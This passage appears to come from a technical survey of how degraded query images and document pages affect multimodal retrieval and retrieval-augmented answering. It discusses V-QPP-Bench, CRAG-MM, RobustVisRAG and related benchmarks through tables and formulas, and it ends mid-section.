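The methods so far rank results by comparing embeddings. A slower option is to re-rank the top results with a second model, as BLIP's matching head does with picture-caption pairs. In *Indexing Multimodal Language Models for Large-scale Image Retrieval*, Tharwat, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general multimodal language model, without training it further. The task was to find other pictures of the same object, so both the query and the gallery were pictures.

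An ordinary embedding search first picks 1,000 candidates. The language model then receives the query and one candidate at a time, with an instruction to answer 1 if the same object appears in both and 0 if it doesn't. The score for the pair is

s = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the model's internal scores for the answers 1 and 0. If a is 2 and b is 0, s is 0.88. The final ranking combines this score with the original similarity.

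Tharwat and colleagues compared Qwen with AMES, a specialised matcher that compares many local features of two pictures. AMES was trained on photographs of landmarks. They measured mean average precision on clean pictures.

| Collection | Embedding search only | With AMES | With Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAS, many kinds of object | 33.4 | 41.9 | 54.4 |
| INSTRE, many kinds of object | 92.6 | 91.9 | 96.4 |
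| Product1M, products | 66.5 | 66.8 | 74.5 |
| ROP+1M, landmarks | 60.7 | 79.5 | 68.1 |

The language model wins everywhere except on landmarks, which are the specialist's own subject.

The robustness test used 50 queries from ILIAS and matching pairs made by altering pictures in ten ways: contrast, brightness, rotation, scale, background scaling, blur, tiling, noise, clutter and occlusion. Each change was made stronger until the matching pair's score fell below a threshold based on that model's scores for hard negatives. Qwen withstood stronger noise, Gaussian blur, occlusion and changes of scale than AMES did. AMES did better on brightness and on tiling, which combines occlusion with a cluttered background. The other changes were easy for all the models.

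In examples from real searches, Qwen also sometimes moved the correct image down the ranking when the lighting was very different or the image had motion blur, and AMES did better. Robustness to Gaussian blur therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to motion blur. When Tharwat and colleagues scrambled the information about where each part of the query image belongs, Qwen's score on ILIAS fell by only 1.8 points. They conclude that the model relies mainly on appearance and little on geometry. This may help explain the trouble with lighting, since a strong change of light alters an object's appearance but not its shape.

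The robustness test is narrower than a retrieval benchmark because it measures when a matching pair's score falls below a fixed threshold, not whether the pair still scores higher than the wrong pictures. With only 50 queries, small differences between the models could easily be due to chance.

The judge's performance also depends on choices unrelated to corruption. With a generic instruction, Qwen scored only 41.0 on ILIAS, slightly below AMES. A smaller version with 3 billion parameters scored 25.3, which is worse than using no judge. The system also has to store the visual features of every gallery picture, which take up about 2 megabytes each at a moderate resolution. Compression reduces this to about 67 kilobytes and lowers the ILIAS score at that resolution from 53.2 to 50.9. The 54.4 in the table comes from larger pictures, which take up more storage.

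AMES is also much faster per pair than Qwen and gives better results when there is little time for each query. With more time, Qwen overtakes it after checking as few as 20 candidates. With a short list, though, Qwen depends heavily on the first search, as BLIP's matching head does.

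## From a corrupted query picture to a wrong answer in V-QPP-Bench

Reranking and corrected embeddings improve a list of results, and a person looking at that list can skip a wrong one, but a retrieval-augmented assistant doesn't show the list. It uses a picture and a question to search a collection such as Wikipedia, then passes the top-ranked results to a multimodal language model, the generator, which writes the answer. Someone who photographs a lake and asks which country it belongs to sees only "Switzerland" or "United States". Recall alone doesn't measure how much a bad photograph affects the accuracy of the answers, because the generator sometimes answers correctly without the right passage and sometimes wrongly with it.

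### Two routes to a wrong answer

A corrupted query picture can lead to a wrong answer in two ways. The retriever may return passages about the wrong lake. The generator also receives the picture and may misinterpret it, even if the passages are right.

Call a search a hit if a passage containing the answer is among the K passages that reach the generator. P(hit) is then R@K, and

accuracy = P(hit) × P(correct | hit) + P(miss) × P(correct | miss)

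The retriever determines P(hit), and the generator determines how often an answer is correct after a hit or a miss. P(correct | miss) is rarely zero, since the model may recognise the lake without the right passage or guess the country from the mountains behind it. Wrong passages can also mislead the model into doing worse than it would without search.

In an invented example, clear photographs produce a hit for 80% of the questions, and the generator correctly answers 85% of the questions with a hit and 20% of those without. Blur lowers these rates to 50%, 70% and 15%. The table shows the accuracy when blur affects neither copy of the picture, one copy or both.

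| | Generator sees the clear picture | Generator sees the blurred picture |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever gets the clear picture | 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 72.0% | 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 59.0% |
| Retriever gets the blurred picture | 0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 52.5% | 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 42.5% |

Blurring only the retriever's copy of the picture lowers the score by 19.5 points, and blurring only the generator's copy lowers it by 13.0. Blurring both lowers it by 29.5 points, slightly less than the sum, because some questions fail whichever copy is blurred.

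The example assumes that the generator does equally well on whichever questions still produce a hit. Real photographs that the search can still match after blurring are probably also easier for the generator to read. Comparing accuracy after hits on clean and blurred pictures would therefore understate the generator's share of the lost accuracy. Giving the search and the generator different copies of the same picture, as in the table, avoids this problem.

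### Ten alterations and five ways to search

*Fix Before Search* introduced V-QPP-Bench in February 2026. V-QPP stands for visual query pre-processing, which means repairing a picture before the search. A team from Jilin University and Michigan State University took 1,128 picture questions from InfoSeek and 3,542 from ViQuAE, two collections of questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. They altered each of the 4,670 pictures in ten ways, one at a time and at a randomly chosen setting, which gave 46,700 altered queries.

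The benchmark covers five ways to search:

- An encoder embeds the picture and compares it with text passages. This is the main set-up.
- BLIP-2 writes a caption for the picture, and a text search uses the caption.
- CLIP compares the picture with about 1.47 million Wikipedia pictures.
- GME embeds the picture and the question together and compares them with Wikipedia pictures and their article titles.
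- Google Lens searches the web with the picture, and the titles of the first five pages serve as passages.

In the main set-up, each InfoSeek question has its own collection of roughly 900 to 1,200 passages of 100 words each. The CLIP and GME searches use 500 questions from ViQuAE, and the Google Lens test uses only 25 questions, so recall can't be compared directly across set-ups.

The ten generators are GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, three sizes of Qwen3-VL and five other open models. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer as a string. This rule is lenient, since "Switzerland or Austria" would pass when the question asks which country a Swiss lake is in.

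### How much recall falls

The table gives the drops in R@5 for the main set-up. They are almost certainly relative, because a drop of 98.6 percentage points would require nearly perfect recall on the original pictures.

| Alteration | Settings | Drop in R@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger scene | picture appears on a screen in one of four scenes | 98.6% |
| Mosaic | picture shares a two-by-two grid with three others | 80.6% |
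| Rotation | 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 49% |
| Flip | horizontal, vertical or both | 33.5% |
| Overlay | another object, 12.5% to 50% of the picture's width and height | 23.1% |
| Crop | 40% to 70% of the width and height remain | 19.1% |
| Noise | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.05 to 0.2 | 12.3% |
| Blur | Gaussian, kernel of 9 to 27 pixels | 5.2% |
| Brightness | multiplied by 0.25, 0.5, 1.5 or 1.75 | 4.7% |
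| Watermark | a place name in the bottom right corner | minimal |

The two largest drops, for the mosaic and the larger scene, come mainly from the retriever having no information about which part of the picture the question concerns, rather than from poor image quality. V-QPP-Bench adds a phrase such as "According to the upper left part of the image" to the mosaic question, and something similar for the larger scene, but the retriever in the main set-up receives only the picture. The same problem arises when someone photographs a crowded supermarket shelf. The larger scenes, which the benchmark calls RealWorld, are also less natural than that name suggests, because a program pastes the picture into one of four fixed templates.

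The drops for rotation and flipping probably have the same cause, which is that the picture is no longer upright. Flipping a picture both ways is identical to turning it by 180 degrees, while a horizontal flip leaves the scene upright and should seldom matter unless the picture contains writing. If horizontal flips cause no drop and the three kinds of flip are equally common, the other two must cause an average drop of about 50%, almost exactly the drop for rotation, to produce the overall drop of 33.5%. The retriever would then be sensitive to pictures that are upside down or on their side, and hardly at all to mirror images. V-QPP-Bench doesn't report the three kinds of flip separately, so this is an inference.

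Noise, blur and brightness changes do much less harm, partly because their settings are fairly mild. The darkest pictures keep 25% of their brightness, whereas SnapBench's highest severity leaves 15%. The encoder also hides some of the blur by shrinking the picture to a width of 224 pixels, which reduces 27 pixels of blur in a photograph 1,000 pixels wide to about 6.

The other set-ups show similar patterns. When searching with captions, R@5 falls to about zero for the larger scenes because the captions describe the wrong things in a cluttered picture. CLIP's picture-to-picture search has fairly low recall even with the original pictures. Among the set-ups with measured recall, GME has the highest.

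### The retriever behind the main results

*Fix Before Search* names nomic-embed-text-v1.5 as the retriever in the main set-up and describes it as a multimodal model, but it is a text encoder and can't embed pictures. Its developer, Nomic, advertises it as "now multimodal" on its model card because a separate model, nomic-embed-vision-v1.5, embeds pictures in the same space. The team most likely used the vision model for the query pictures and the text model for the passages, though the paper names only the text model.

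To make the two encoders work together, Nussbaum, Duderstadt and Mulyar (2024), in *Nomic Embed Vision*, froze the text encoder and trained an image encoder to place each picture near its caption, using about 1.5 billion picture-text pairs. Because the text encoder never changed, it kept its quality in text search. Together, the encoders are weaker than CLIP at matching pictures with text, with an average retrieval score of 0.469 on the DataComp benchmark, compared with 0.527 for CLIP ViT-B/16. Training used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, a size at which each picture in a mosaic gets at most 112 by 112 pixels. Small random crops are the only variation that they mention, and training did not deliberately include rotated pictures, which are presumably rare on the web.

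The uncertainty about the encoder affects the exact percentages more than the conclusion, because the alterations usually lowered recall for GME and CLIP ViT-B/32 too.

### From wrong passages to wrong answers

*Fix Before Search* shows final-answer accuracy for the main set-up only in charts without printed values. Altered pictures lowered accuracy for every model. The alterations that hurt recall most, such as the larger scene, the mosaic and rotation, also caused large losses in accuracy. Noise, blur and brightness changes caused small losses.

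Printed examples in V-QPP-Bench show three outcomes of a failed search. For an overexposed photograph of the Casa de les Punxes in Barcelona, the search returned a passage on Art Nouveau that mentions a different architect, and the model named that architect. For an upside-down photograph of a lake in India, the search returned a passage about an ancient temple site, and the model answered "Pakistan", a country that the printed passage doesn't mention. For a flipped photograph of a Swiss lake, the search returned a passage about a hydroelectric project, and the model declined to answer. Only the first error clearly came from the passage. The accuracy score counts all three as equally wrong, although a refusal does less harm to a user than a confident false answer.

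Watermarks give the clearest evidence for the second route. They barely change recall but considerably lower the accuracy of some models. In one example, the question asks which country a lake is in, and the photograph is watermarked "San Francisco, California". The search returned the same passage with and without the watermark, and that passage places the lake in Switzerland. The model answered "Switzerland" for the original picture and "United States" for the watermarked one. This watermark is unusually misleading because it suggests a wrong answer to a question about location, and a photographer's name would probably mislead the model less.

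In V-QPP-Bench's published procedure, the retriever and the generator always receive the same picture, whether altered or repaired, so the results can't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from each route, except roughly for watermarks. A direct test would use the four combinations of clear and altered copies from the invented example. It would need no new data, because the benchmark already has the original of every altered picture.

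### Accuracy with Google Lens

The paper prints accuracies only for the Google Lens set-up. The model answered 56% of the 25 questions correctly with the original pictures. The table shows its accuracy with altered pictures, first without repair and then after three kinds of repair. "Ideal repair" applies the tool that reverses the alteration, with the correct settings. In the last two columns, a model chooses the tools, first one without special training and then one that the team fine-tuned for the purpose.

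| Alteration | No repair | Ideal repair | Untrained model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger scene | 12 | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| Mosaic | 16 | 64 | 24 | 36 |
| Rotation | 44 | 52 | 32 | 48 |
| Flip | 40 | 56 | 32 | 48 |
| Overlay | 44 | 48 | 36 | 40 |
| Crop | 40 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| Noise | 44 | 40 | 40 | 48 |
| Blur | 52 | 44 | 36 | 48 |
| Brightness | 48 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Watermark | 12 | 56 | 8 | 60 |
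| Mean, recomputed | 35.2 | 48.8 | 28.8 | 45.6 |

The published averages are 37.6, 49.3, 30.8 and 45.4, which don't match the rows, so the table gives recomputed ones.

Each question is worth 4 points, and differences of one or two questions are not meaningful here because scores vary by chance. Undoing a rotation or a flip, or cutting the right picture out of a mosaic, restores the original picture exactly. The ideal repair should therefore score about 56 in all three rows, but it scores 52, 56 and 64. The mosaic's question also contains the extra phrase about location, which might help or hurt a little.

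Watermarks lowered accuracy from 56% to 12%, a much larger drop than their minimal effect on recall in the main set-up would suggest. The generator may have taken the place name in the watermark as the answer, or Google Lens may have read it and returned pages about San Francisco. V-QPP-Bench did not measure recall for Google Lens, so either explanation is possible.

### Repair tools and the damage they can't undo

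The benchmark has eight tools, one each for rotating the picture, flipping it, adjusting its brightness, reducing blur, reducing noise, cropping to a region, covering a region with white, and locating an object from a description. The locating tool is the model Grounding DINO.

The right tool restores every pixel of a rotated, flipped or mosaic picture. When the picture appears on a screen within a larger scene, cropping to the screen can recover most of the lost accuracy, but it can't restore fine detail if the picture was shrunk to fit the screen.

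Other damage is permanent to some degree:

- Cropping removes parts of the picture for good. The ideal repair for a cropped picture is to leave it alone, since a tool that filled in the missing parts would be inventing them.
- An overlay or a watermark hides what lies under it. Covering it with white removes the distraction but not the gap, and the largest overlays hide a quarter of the picture.
- Brightening pushes light pixels to the maximum value of 255. A pixel of 200 multiplied by 1.5 would be 300, so it becomes 255, and dividing by 1.5 then gives 170 instead of 200.
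- Noise replaces the original pixel values with random ones around them. The tool averages similar patches, which also smooths away real detail.
- Blur mixes neighbouring pixels. The tool estimates a sharp picture that would produce the blurred one, but it always assumes a blur of 15 pixels, although the benchmark's blurs range from 9 to 27.

The last point shows that the ideal repair is ideal only in its choice of tool and settings, so a better deblurring program could score higher. The same point explains why the repaired pictures scored no better than the damaged ones under noise, blur and changed brightness, where there was little accuracy to regain anyway. The claim in the abstract of *Fix Before Search* that ideal repair recovers "near-perfect performance" holds for the reversible alterations but not for these three.

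### Why untrained models repair badly

With Google Lens, mean accuracy was 28.8% when an untrained model repaired the pictures, compared with 35.2% when they were left unrepaired. Accuracy was lower for nine of the ten alterations, though most of the differences were only one to three questions. In the main set-up, even GPT-4o and the largest Qwen3-VL model gained little, mostly on rotated and flipped pictures, and models such as LLaVA-NeXT made some kinds of picture worse.

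V-QPP-Bench scores repairs on tool selection accuracy, the share of pictures for which a model picks the right tools, and on a parameter score, which measures how close the model's settings are to the correct ones. Untrained models relied on a few tools for every kind of damage and often chose wrong settings. A wrong setting can be as bad as no repair. For example, turning a picture by 90 degrees when it needs 270 leaves it upside down.

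The procedure makes the task harder than necessary. *Fix Before Search* describes a model that diagnoses the picture step by step, but the published algorithm requires the complete list of repairs in a single reply. The model never receives a repaired picture, so it can't detect and correct a rotation in the wrong direction.

The scores also have two flaws, one that makes the models look worse than they are and one that makes them look better. Rotating a picture by 180 degrees perfectly undoes a flip in both directions, but tool selection accuracy counts this repair as wrong because the expected tool was the flip. Brightness settings are scored as e^(−0.5d), where d is the distance between the chosen factor and the correct one. If the corruption made a picture 1.75 times as bright, the correct factor is 0.57, but a model that chooses 1.2 makes the picture even brighter and still scores 0.73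 out of 1.

### Fine-tuning a small model to choose the repairs

The team then trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, to choose the repairs. The training set had 1,000 examples, made from ten altered versions of each of 100 pictures, and paired each example with the correct list of tools and settings. They used LoRA, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. After three passes through the examples, the model roughly matched or beat GPT-4o at choosing tools. Its settings were better than every other model's for most alterations, but GPT-4o's were better for rotation and flipping.

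The fine-tuned model only repaired the pictures, and the original Qwen3-VL-4B wrote the answers. Recall and accuracy rose for nearly all alterations, most of all for the larger scene, the mosaic and rotation. With caption search, recall on the larger scenes rose from near zero almost to the level of the ideal repair. The repairs also improved searches with GME and CLIP.

With Google Lens, mean accuracy rose from 35.2% without repair to 45.6% with it. Almost all of this gain came from the larger scene, the mosaic and the watermark, where the mean rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. Over the other seven alterations it went from 44.6% to 45.1%, a negligible change with 25 questions. These seven include noise, blur and brightness, the alterations closest to ordinary image corruption.

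The gain may also depend on how closely the test resembles the training. The test pictures were new, but the same program altered them, using the same four scenes, the same watermark text in the same corner and the same few angles. A model can learn to recognise these ten patterns without learning to repair photographs in general. The benchmark doesn't test pictures tilted by 20 degrees or screens photographed at an angle, though phone users take both. It also doesn't test pictures with several faults, though the team's program can produce them.

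A repair model should also leave good pictures alone. The fine-tuning examples included no unaltered pictures, and only cropped pictures had an empty list of repairs as the correct answer. Anyone building an assistant whose users mostly submit good photographs would need to know how often the model damages them.

### Real photographs from smart glasses

V-QPP-Bench alters pictures with a program, whereas *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, uses photographs with real faults. CRAG-MM has 7,943 pictures, of which 6,248 come from smart glasses or show a first-person view, along with about 6,500 single questions and 2,000 conversations. Wang and colleagues asked the photographers to take some pictures under poor conditions, so the faults are often deliberate. The collection includes 300 dark pictures, 215 blurred ones, 401 that cut off part of the object, 124 with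 something in front of the object and 167 rotated by more than 10 degrees.

An assistant can use CLIP to search the collection's 68,000 pictures, each of which comes with facts about what it shows. The pictures cover 93.4% of the objects in the questions, but searching with the full photograph finds the right picture for only 51.9%. When people cropped the photographs by hand, recall rose to 58.0%, which closed only about 15% of the gap to 93.4%.

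This is much less than the ideal repair achieves for the larger scenes in V-QPP-Bench, where cropping returns a picture that was a good query before the program pasted it into a scene. In a photograph from smart glasses, the object may still be small, dark or seen from an odd angle after cropping. Wang and colleagues also filled the collection with hard negatives. So clutter is only a small part of why these searches fail.

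The benchmark's main score, truthfulness, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, and averages the points over all questions. If an assistant answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, 20 wrongly and declines the rest, its truthfulness is 30%. The table shows the truthfulness of several models on single questions.

| Model | No search | Picture search | Picture and web search |
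|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 18.4 | 22.5 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2 | 12.6 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | −4.6 | −2.1 | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −9.3 | −29.5 | −37.7 |

Adding results from the same picture search made Claude 3.7 Sonnet less truthful and Llama 3.2 90B slightly more truthful. Claude's wrong answers rose from 40.2% to 54.0%, and its correct answers fell from 30.9% to 24.5%. Llama's correct answers also fell, from 28.2% to 13.5%, but it made fewer errors because it declined to answer 71.0% of the questions instead of 39.1%. So P(correct | miss) depends heavily on how a generator treats passages that don't fit the picture.

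Three commercial systems with their own search tools, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, also did worse on the low-quality pictures. Their truthfulness fell by up to 46%, which is probably a relative drop. The hardest pictures were dark ones, where the best system reached only 20%, and those with something in front of the object, where the best reached 24%. Across pictures of every quality, the GPT-5 system scored highest, at 32.2%. These systems date from September 2025, and newer ones may do better.

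Comparing good and bad pictures gives weaker evidence than V-QPP-Bench does, because the bad pictures have no clean versions. Dark pictures may show different objects, such as buildings at night, that are harder to identify in any light. Some groups are also small. The public test set contains about 30% of the data, so it would have fewer than 40 pictures with something in front of the object.

The winning system in a public competition on CRAG-MM had fairly stable truthfulness across picture qualities. It answered only 29.3% of the single questions correctly, less than half of GPT-5's 62.7%, but it declined to answer 61.2% and gave wrong answers to only 9.6%. Its stability may come from declining so often, since a system that declines when its confidence is low loses fewer points on a dark photograph than one that guesses.

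On low-quality photographs, adding picture search to models with no other tools changed truthfulness by −11% to +10%, depending on the fault. Wang and colleagues conclude that such pictures need proper preparation or a smarter search. They don't report the search's recall for each fault, and the search and the generator receive the same photograph, so CRAG-MM can't separate a fault's effect on the search from its effect on the generator either.

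## Assistants that retrieve and read degraded document pages

V-QPP-Bench and CRAG-MM test flawed query images against a clean collection. When an assistant answers typed questions about scanned contracts or old reports, the damage is instead in the collection, as in a text search over corrupted photographs. The search may miss a damaged page, and if it finds the page, the generator may still misread it.

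Many document assistants convert each page to text with optical character recognition (OCR) and search the text. Others store the pages as images, which keeps charts and layout and avoids OCR errors. VisRAG, for example, embeds the pages and the typed question with one multimodal model, MiniCPM-V 2.0, and passes the most similar pages to a second model, MiniCPM-V 2.6, which writes the answer.

VisRAG stores one embedding per page. ColPali and its relatives store one for each patch of the page and compare them with the question piece by piece, which is known as late interaction. Qiao, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Visual Document Retrieval with Late Interaction*, give the score as

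s(Q, D) = Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(qᵢ, dⱼ)

where qᵢ is the embedding of the i-th piece of the question and dⱼ that of the j-th patch. Each piece of the question picks its best patch, and the score adds up these best matches. On the clean pages of ViDoRe, a benchmark for document search, ColQwen2, a model of this type, averaged 88.0 on nDCG@5, which rewards correct pages for ranking high in the top five. A version with a single embedding per page averaged 62.5.

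### Programmed damage and photographed printouts

*RobustVisRAG* is a modified VisRAG from National Taiwan University and Microsoft, published in February 2026. The team trained and tested it on pages with two kinds of damage.

For the synthetic kind, a program degraded pages from existing question-answering collections, including charts, slides and business documents. Each page received one of 12 degradations at one of five severities, both picked at random. The degradations are changes of exposure and contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression, three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur. The test has 3,607 questions from six collections. Its gallery is less uniform than those in the photo-search tests, because a page with strong zoom blur may be ranked against a lightly compressed one.

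For the real kind, the team printed pages and photographed them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Supplementary Material of RobustVisRAG*, describe the five conditions:

- blur, from a shutter speed of a third of a second and a slightly moving hand
- low light, from an exposure setting that lets in an eighth of the usual light
- low resolution, from wide-angle shots cropped to the page
- shadow, from a hand or an object in front of the lamp
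- damage to the paper, from handwritten marks, folds and crumpling

These photographs were used only for testing, with 1,891 questions. DocVQA, a collection of business documents, supplied 591 of the questions, and ArXivQA, which covers figures in scientific papers, supplied 300. GPT-4o wrote the other 1,000 questions from clean pages of RVL-CDIP, an archive of office documents, and people checked those questions.

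The published average for photographed pages covers these three collections. The clean average covers six, including DocVQA and a larger set of ArXivQA questions but not RVL-CDIP. The difference between the two averages would therefore reflect the change in collections as well as the effect of the camera. Only DocVQA has the same 591 questions and 741 pages in clean, synthetic and photographed form.

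### A token that collects the damage

VisRAG's picture encoder cuts a page into patches and represents each by a token, a list of numbers. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others, so traces of blur or shadow mix with the content of the page. RobustVisRAG adds one extra token, z, and lets information flow only towards it. In each layer it is updated by

z ← z + Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ is the information from patch j and αⱼ its weight. The patch tokens can't read z. The aim is for z to collect the signs of damage while the patch tokens represent the content.

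This one-way rule doesn't make z represent damage, so training adds a penalty called NCDM (non-causal distortion modelling):

L_NCDM = max(0, ‖zₐ − zₚ‖² − ‖zₐ − zₙ‖² + δ)

Pages a and p have the same type of degradation, page n has a different type, and δ is a margin. Suppose δ is 0.2 and the squared distance between a and p is 0.5. If the squared distance between a and n is 0.6, the penalty is 0.1, and it falls to zero once that distance reaches 0.7.

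A second penalty, CSA (causal semantic alignment), uses a clean and a degraded copy of the same page. Let sᵢ be the final token of patch i on the clean copy, s′ᵢ the token on the degraded copy, z′ the degraded copy's damage token and T the number of patches:

L_SIL = (1/T) Σᵢ [1 − cos(s′ᵢ, sᵢ) + |cos(s′ᵢ, z′)|]

L_FSAL = (1/T) Σᵢ ‖s′ᵢ − sᵢ‖²

L_CSA = L_SIL + 0.2 L_FSAL

The first cosine term pulls each degraded token towards its clean counterpart, and the second pushes it towards a right angle with the damage token. L_FSAL also penalises differences in length. The retriever trains on a CLIP-like objective that matches questions to pages, plus 0.5 L_CSA and 0.05 L_NCDM. The generator's image encoder trains only on L_CSA + 0.03 L_NCDM, without questions or answers, and the generator's language model stays frozen.

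RobustVisRAG drops the extra token at inference. The patch tokens never attend to it, so removing it doesn't change them, and RobustVisRAG takes no more compute to run than VisRAG.

*RobustVisRAG* presents this as causal separation, in which the embedding approximates the one the undamaged page would have had. The penalties encourage this but can't guarantee it, since two vectors at right angles can still carry related information. The damage token also contributes less than the design suggests. On photographed pages, the full system improves on VisRAG by 7.4 points in retrieval and 12.4 in answer accuracy. The gains are still 5.5 and 8.8 points without L_NCDM, but only 1.8 and 2.7 without L_CSA. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from pulling degraded pages towards their clean versions, which also accounted for most of SPARC's gain.

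### Finding the page

The retrieval score is MRR@10. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of the first correct page, or zero if no correct page is in the top ten, and MRR@10 is the mean of these scores. For example, four queries with the first correct page at rank 1, rank 2, rank 4 and outside the top ten give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0) / 4, or 43.8 on a scale of 100. The table covers the synthetic test and the like-for-like comparison on DocVQA.

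| Retriever | Six collections, clean | Synthetic damage | Relative drop | DocVQA, clean | DocVQA, photographed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 on OCR text | 53.3 | 32.8 | 38.5% | 70.9 | 56.9 | 19.7% |
| NV-Embed-v2 on OCR text | 72.4 | 47.7 | 34.2% | 73.9 | 65.1 | 11.9% |
| MiniCPM on OCR text, fine-tuned | 74.9 | 48.5 | 35.2% | 79.2 | 68.1 | 14.0% |
| ColPali, fine-tuned | 74.6 | 61.2 | 17.9% | 78.6 | 48.5 | 38.3% |
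| VisRAG | 77.6 | 66.0 | 15.0% | 75.2 | 65.4 | 13.0% |
| VisRAG with FARE | 78.4 | 69.1 | 11.9% | 76.8 | 67.2 | 12.5% |
| RobustVisRAG | 80.1 | 73.2 | 8.6% | 77.5 | 72.4 | 6.6% |

RobustVisRAG scores highest on both kinds of damaged pages and has the smallest relative drop. On the three photographed collections together, VisRAG scores 56.5, VisRAG fine-tuned on the same clean and synthetic pages 58.3, the version with FARE 59.4 and RobustVisRAG 63.8. FARE is a form of adversarial training that teaches the image encoder to keep its embeddings stable under tiny, deliberately harmful pixel changes. It adds only about 1 point, as one might expect, since such changes are too small to resemble a shadow or a crease.

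The paper concludes that searching page images is inherently more stable than searching OCR text, but its results support this only for synthetic damage. On photographed DocVQA pages, the fine-tuned OCR retriever finds pages better than VisRAG, and ColPali loses almost two-fifths of its score. One possible reason is that late interaction relies on the single best patch for each token in the question, so a smudge over one word can remove the match. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

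### Answers, and why restoration gained little

The next table shows the share of correct answers when the generator receives only the top-ranked page. In the restoration rows, a program repairs every page before an unmodified VisRAG searches and reads it. PromptIR is a general-purpose restoration model. UniRestore, by some of the same researchers as RobustVisRAG, is meant to improve results on later tasks as well as the picture's appearance.

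| System | Clean | Synthetic damage | Relative drop | Photographed, three collections | DocVQA, clean → photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisRAG | 50.4 | 42.0 | 16.7% | 43.0 | 61.3 → 48.4 |
| PromptIR, then VisRAG | 50.6 | 42.3 | 16.4% | 40.4 | 61.8 → 39.3 |
| UniRestore, then VisRAG | 51.7 | 44.7 | 13.6% | 46.3 | not given |
| VisRAG with FARE | 54.8 | 45.0 | 18.0% | 48.3 | 72.8 → 57.1 |
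| RobustVisRAG | 58.2 | 48.0 | 17.5% | 55.4 | 77.0 → 70.4 |

RobustVisRAG answers the most questions correctly in every column. On synthetic damage, though, its lead over VisRAG shrinks from 7.8 points on clean pages to 6.1 on degraded ones, and its relative drop in accuracy is slightly larger, so it is not more robust by this measure. The evidence for its robustness comes from the photographs, where it loses 8.6% of its accuracy on DocVQA and VisRAG loses 21.0%.

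Restoring the pages with PromptIR raised accuracy on synthetic damage by 0.3 points and lowered it on photographs by 2.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that restoration may introduce artefacts or distort clean pages. Scores on clean pages rose slightly, which doesn't support the second explanation. The DocVQA photographs are more informative, because restoration barely changed the search there (from 65.4 to 64.9) but lowered answer accuracy by 9 points. A restored page can look cleaner and still have the wrong digit in a table, which affects reading the page much more than finding it. Restoration also can't recover a word lost in a crease.

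The result does not settle whether restoration helps in general. UniRestore gained 3.3 points on photographs, about a quarter of RobustVisRAG's gain, without any change to VisRAG. RobustVisRAG was also trained on degraded document pages, while the VisRAG in the restoration rows was not, so a fairer test would combine restoration with a VisRAG fine-tuned on such pages. *DocIntent* (2026) gives a model tools to rotate a page, flatten it, remove shadows and reduce blur, plus a command to undo a repair that made the page worse, which the repair models in V-QPP-Bench did not have.

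### How much of the loss comes from reading

The team tested the generators with the correct page supplied, and also ran VisRAG's generator on the pages that RobustVisRAG's search had found. These tests help estimate how much of the gain comes from better search and how much from better reading. On photographed pages, accuracy rises from 43.0% to 44.7% when only the search improves, and to 55.4% when the generator's encoder improves as well. By this estimate, better search contributes 1.7 of the 12.4 points and better reading contributes 10.7.

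This split is less certain because the new encoder gains only 6.4 points (from 62.7% to 69.0%) when both generators receive the correct page. A better reader should normally gain less when some of the pages are wrong, so the extra 4 points are odd. Perhaps a neighbouring page of the same document sometimes contains the answer, or the two generators didn't read the same search results.

That comparison explains RobustVisRAG's gain. To split the loss that damage causes in the original VisRAG, one needs the DocVQA results.

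| VisRAG on DocVQA | Clean | Synthetic damage | Photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, MRR@10 | 75.2 | 69.0 | 65.4 |
| Accuracy with the page that the search found | 61.3 | 51.6 | 48.4 |
| Accuracy with the correct page supplied | 83.1 | 69.7 | 70.1 |

An assistant's accuracy depends on its hit rate and on its chance of answering correctly after a hit and after a miss. The last row can stand in for the chance after a hit. The chance after a miss is unknown and is assumed here to be 20%. The accuracies then imply hit rates of 65.4% for clean pages, 63.6% for pages with synthetic damage and 56.7% for photographs. Worse reading accounts for about 8.6 of the 9.6 points lost to synthetic damage. For photographs, it accounts for 7.4 to 8.5 of the 12.9 points lost, or 57% to 66%, depending on whether one counts the damage to search or to reading first.

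If the generator answers correctly after 10% of search misses, reading errors account for 65% to 71% of the loss on photographs, and if it answers correctly after 30%, they account for 47% to 60%. As with blurred photographs, the pages that the search still finds are probably easier to read than the rest, so the search may account for more of the loss than these figures imply. Even so, fixing only the search would leave much of the loss.

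Reading can be a bottleneck even when retrieval is perfect. In *Loud and Clear*, Jo, Jang and Mo (2026) gave generators the correct pages and varied the number of visual tokens, which determines how much page detail reaches the model. Increasing it from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens per question improved accuracy by 15.2 points. Their method also adds OCR text from the relevant regions to the page images, and the combination did better than either alone. Extra tokens might help even more on degraded pages if they preserve faint letters, but they would also preserve the noise.

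### Tests on archive scans

*Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about OCR. The study used 4,196 pages from a US Department of Energy archive, and two annotators graded each page from 0 (a digital original) to 3 (almost illegible). A language model wrote ten questions per page. ColQwen2 searched the page images, while two other pipelines searched text extracted by Nougat, an OCR model for documents, or by Llama 3.2, a multimodal model with 90 billion parameters. The table shows each pipeline's mean reciprocal rank out of 100.

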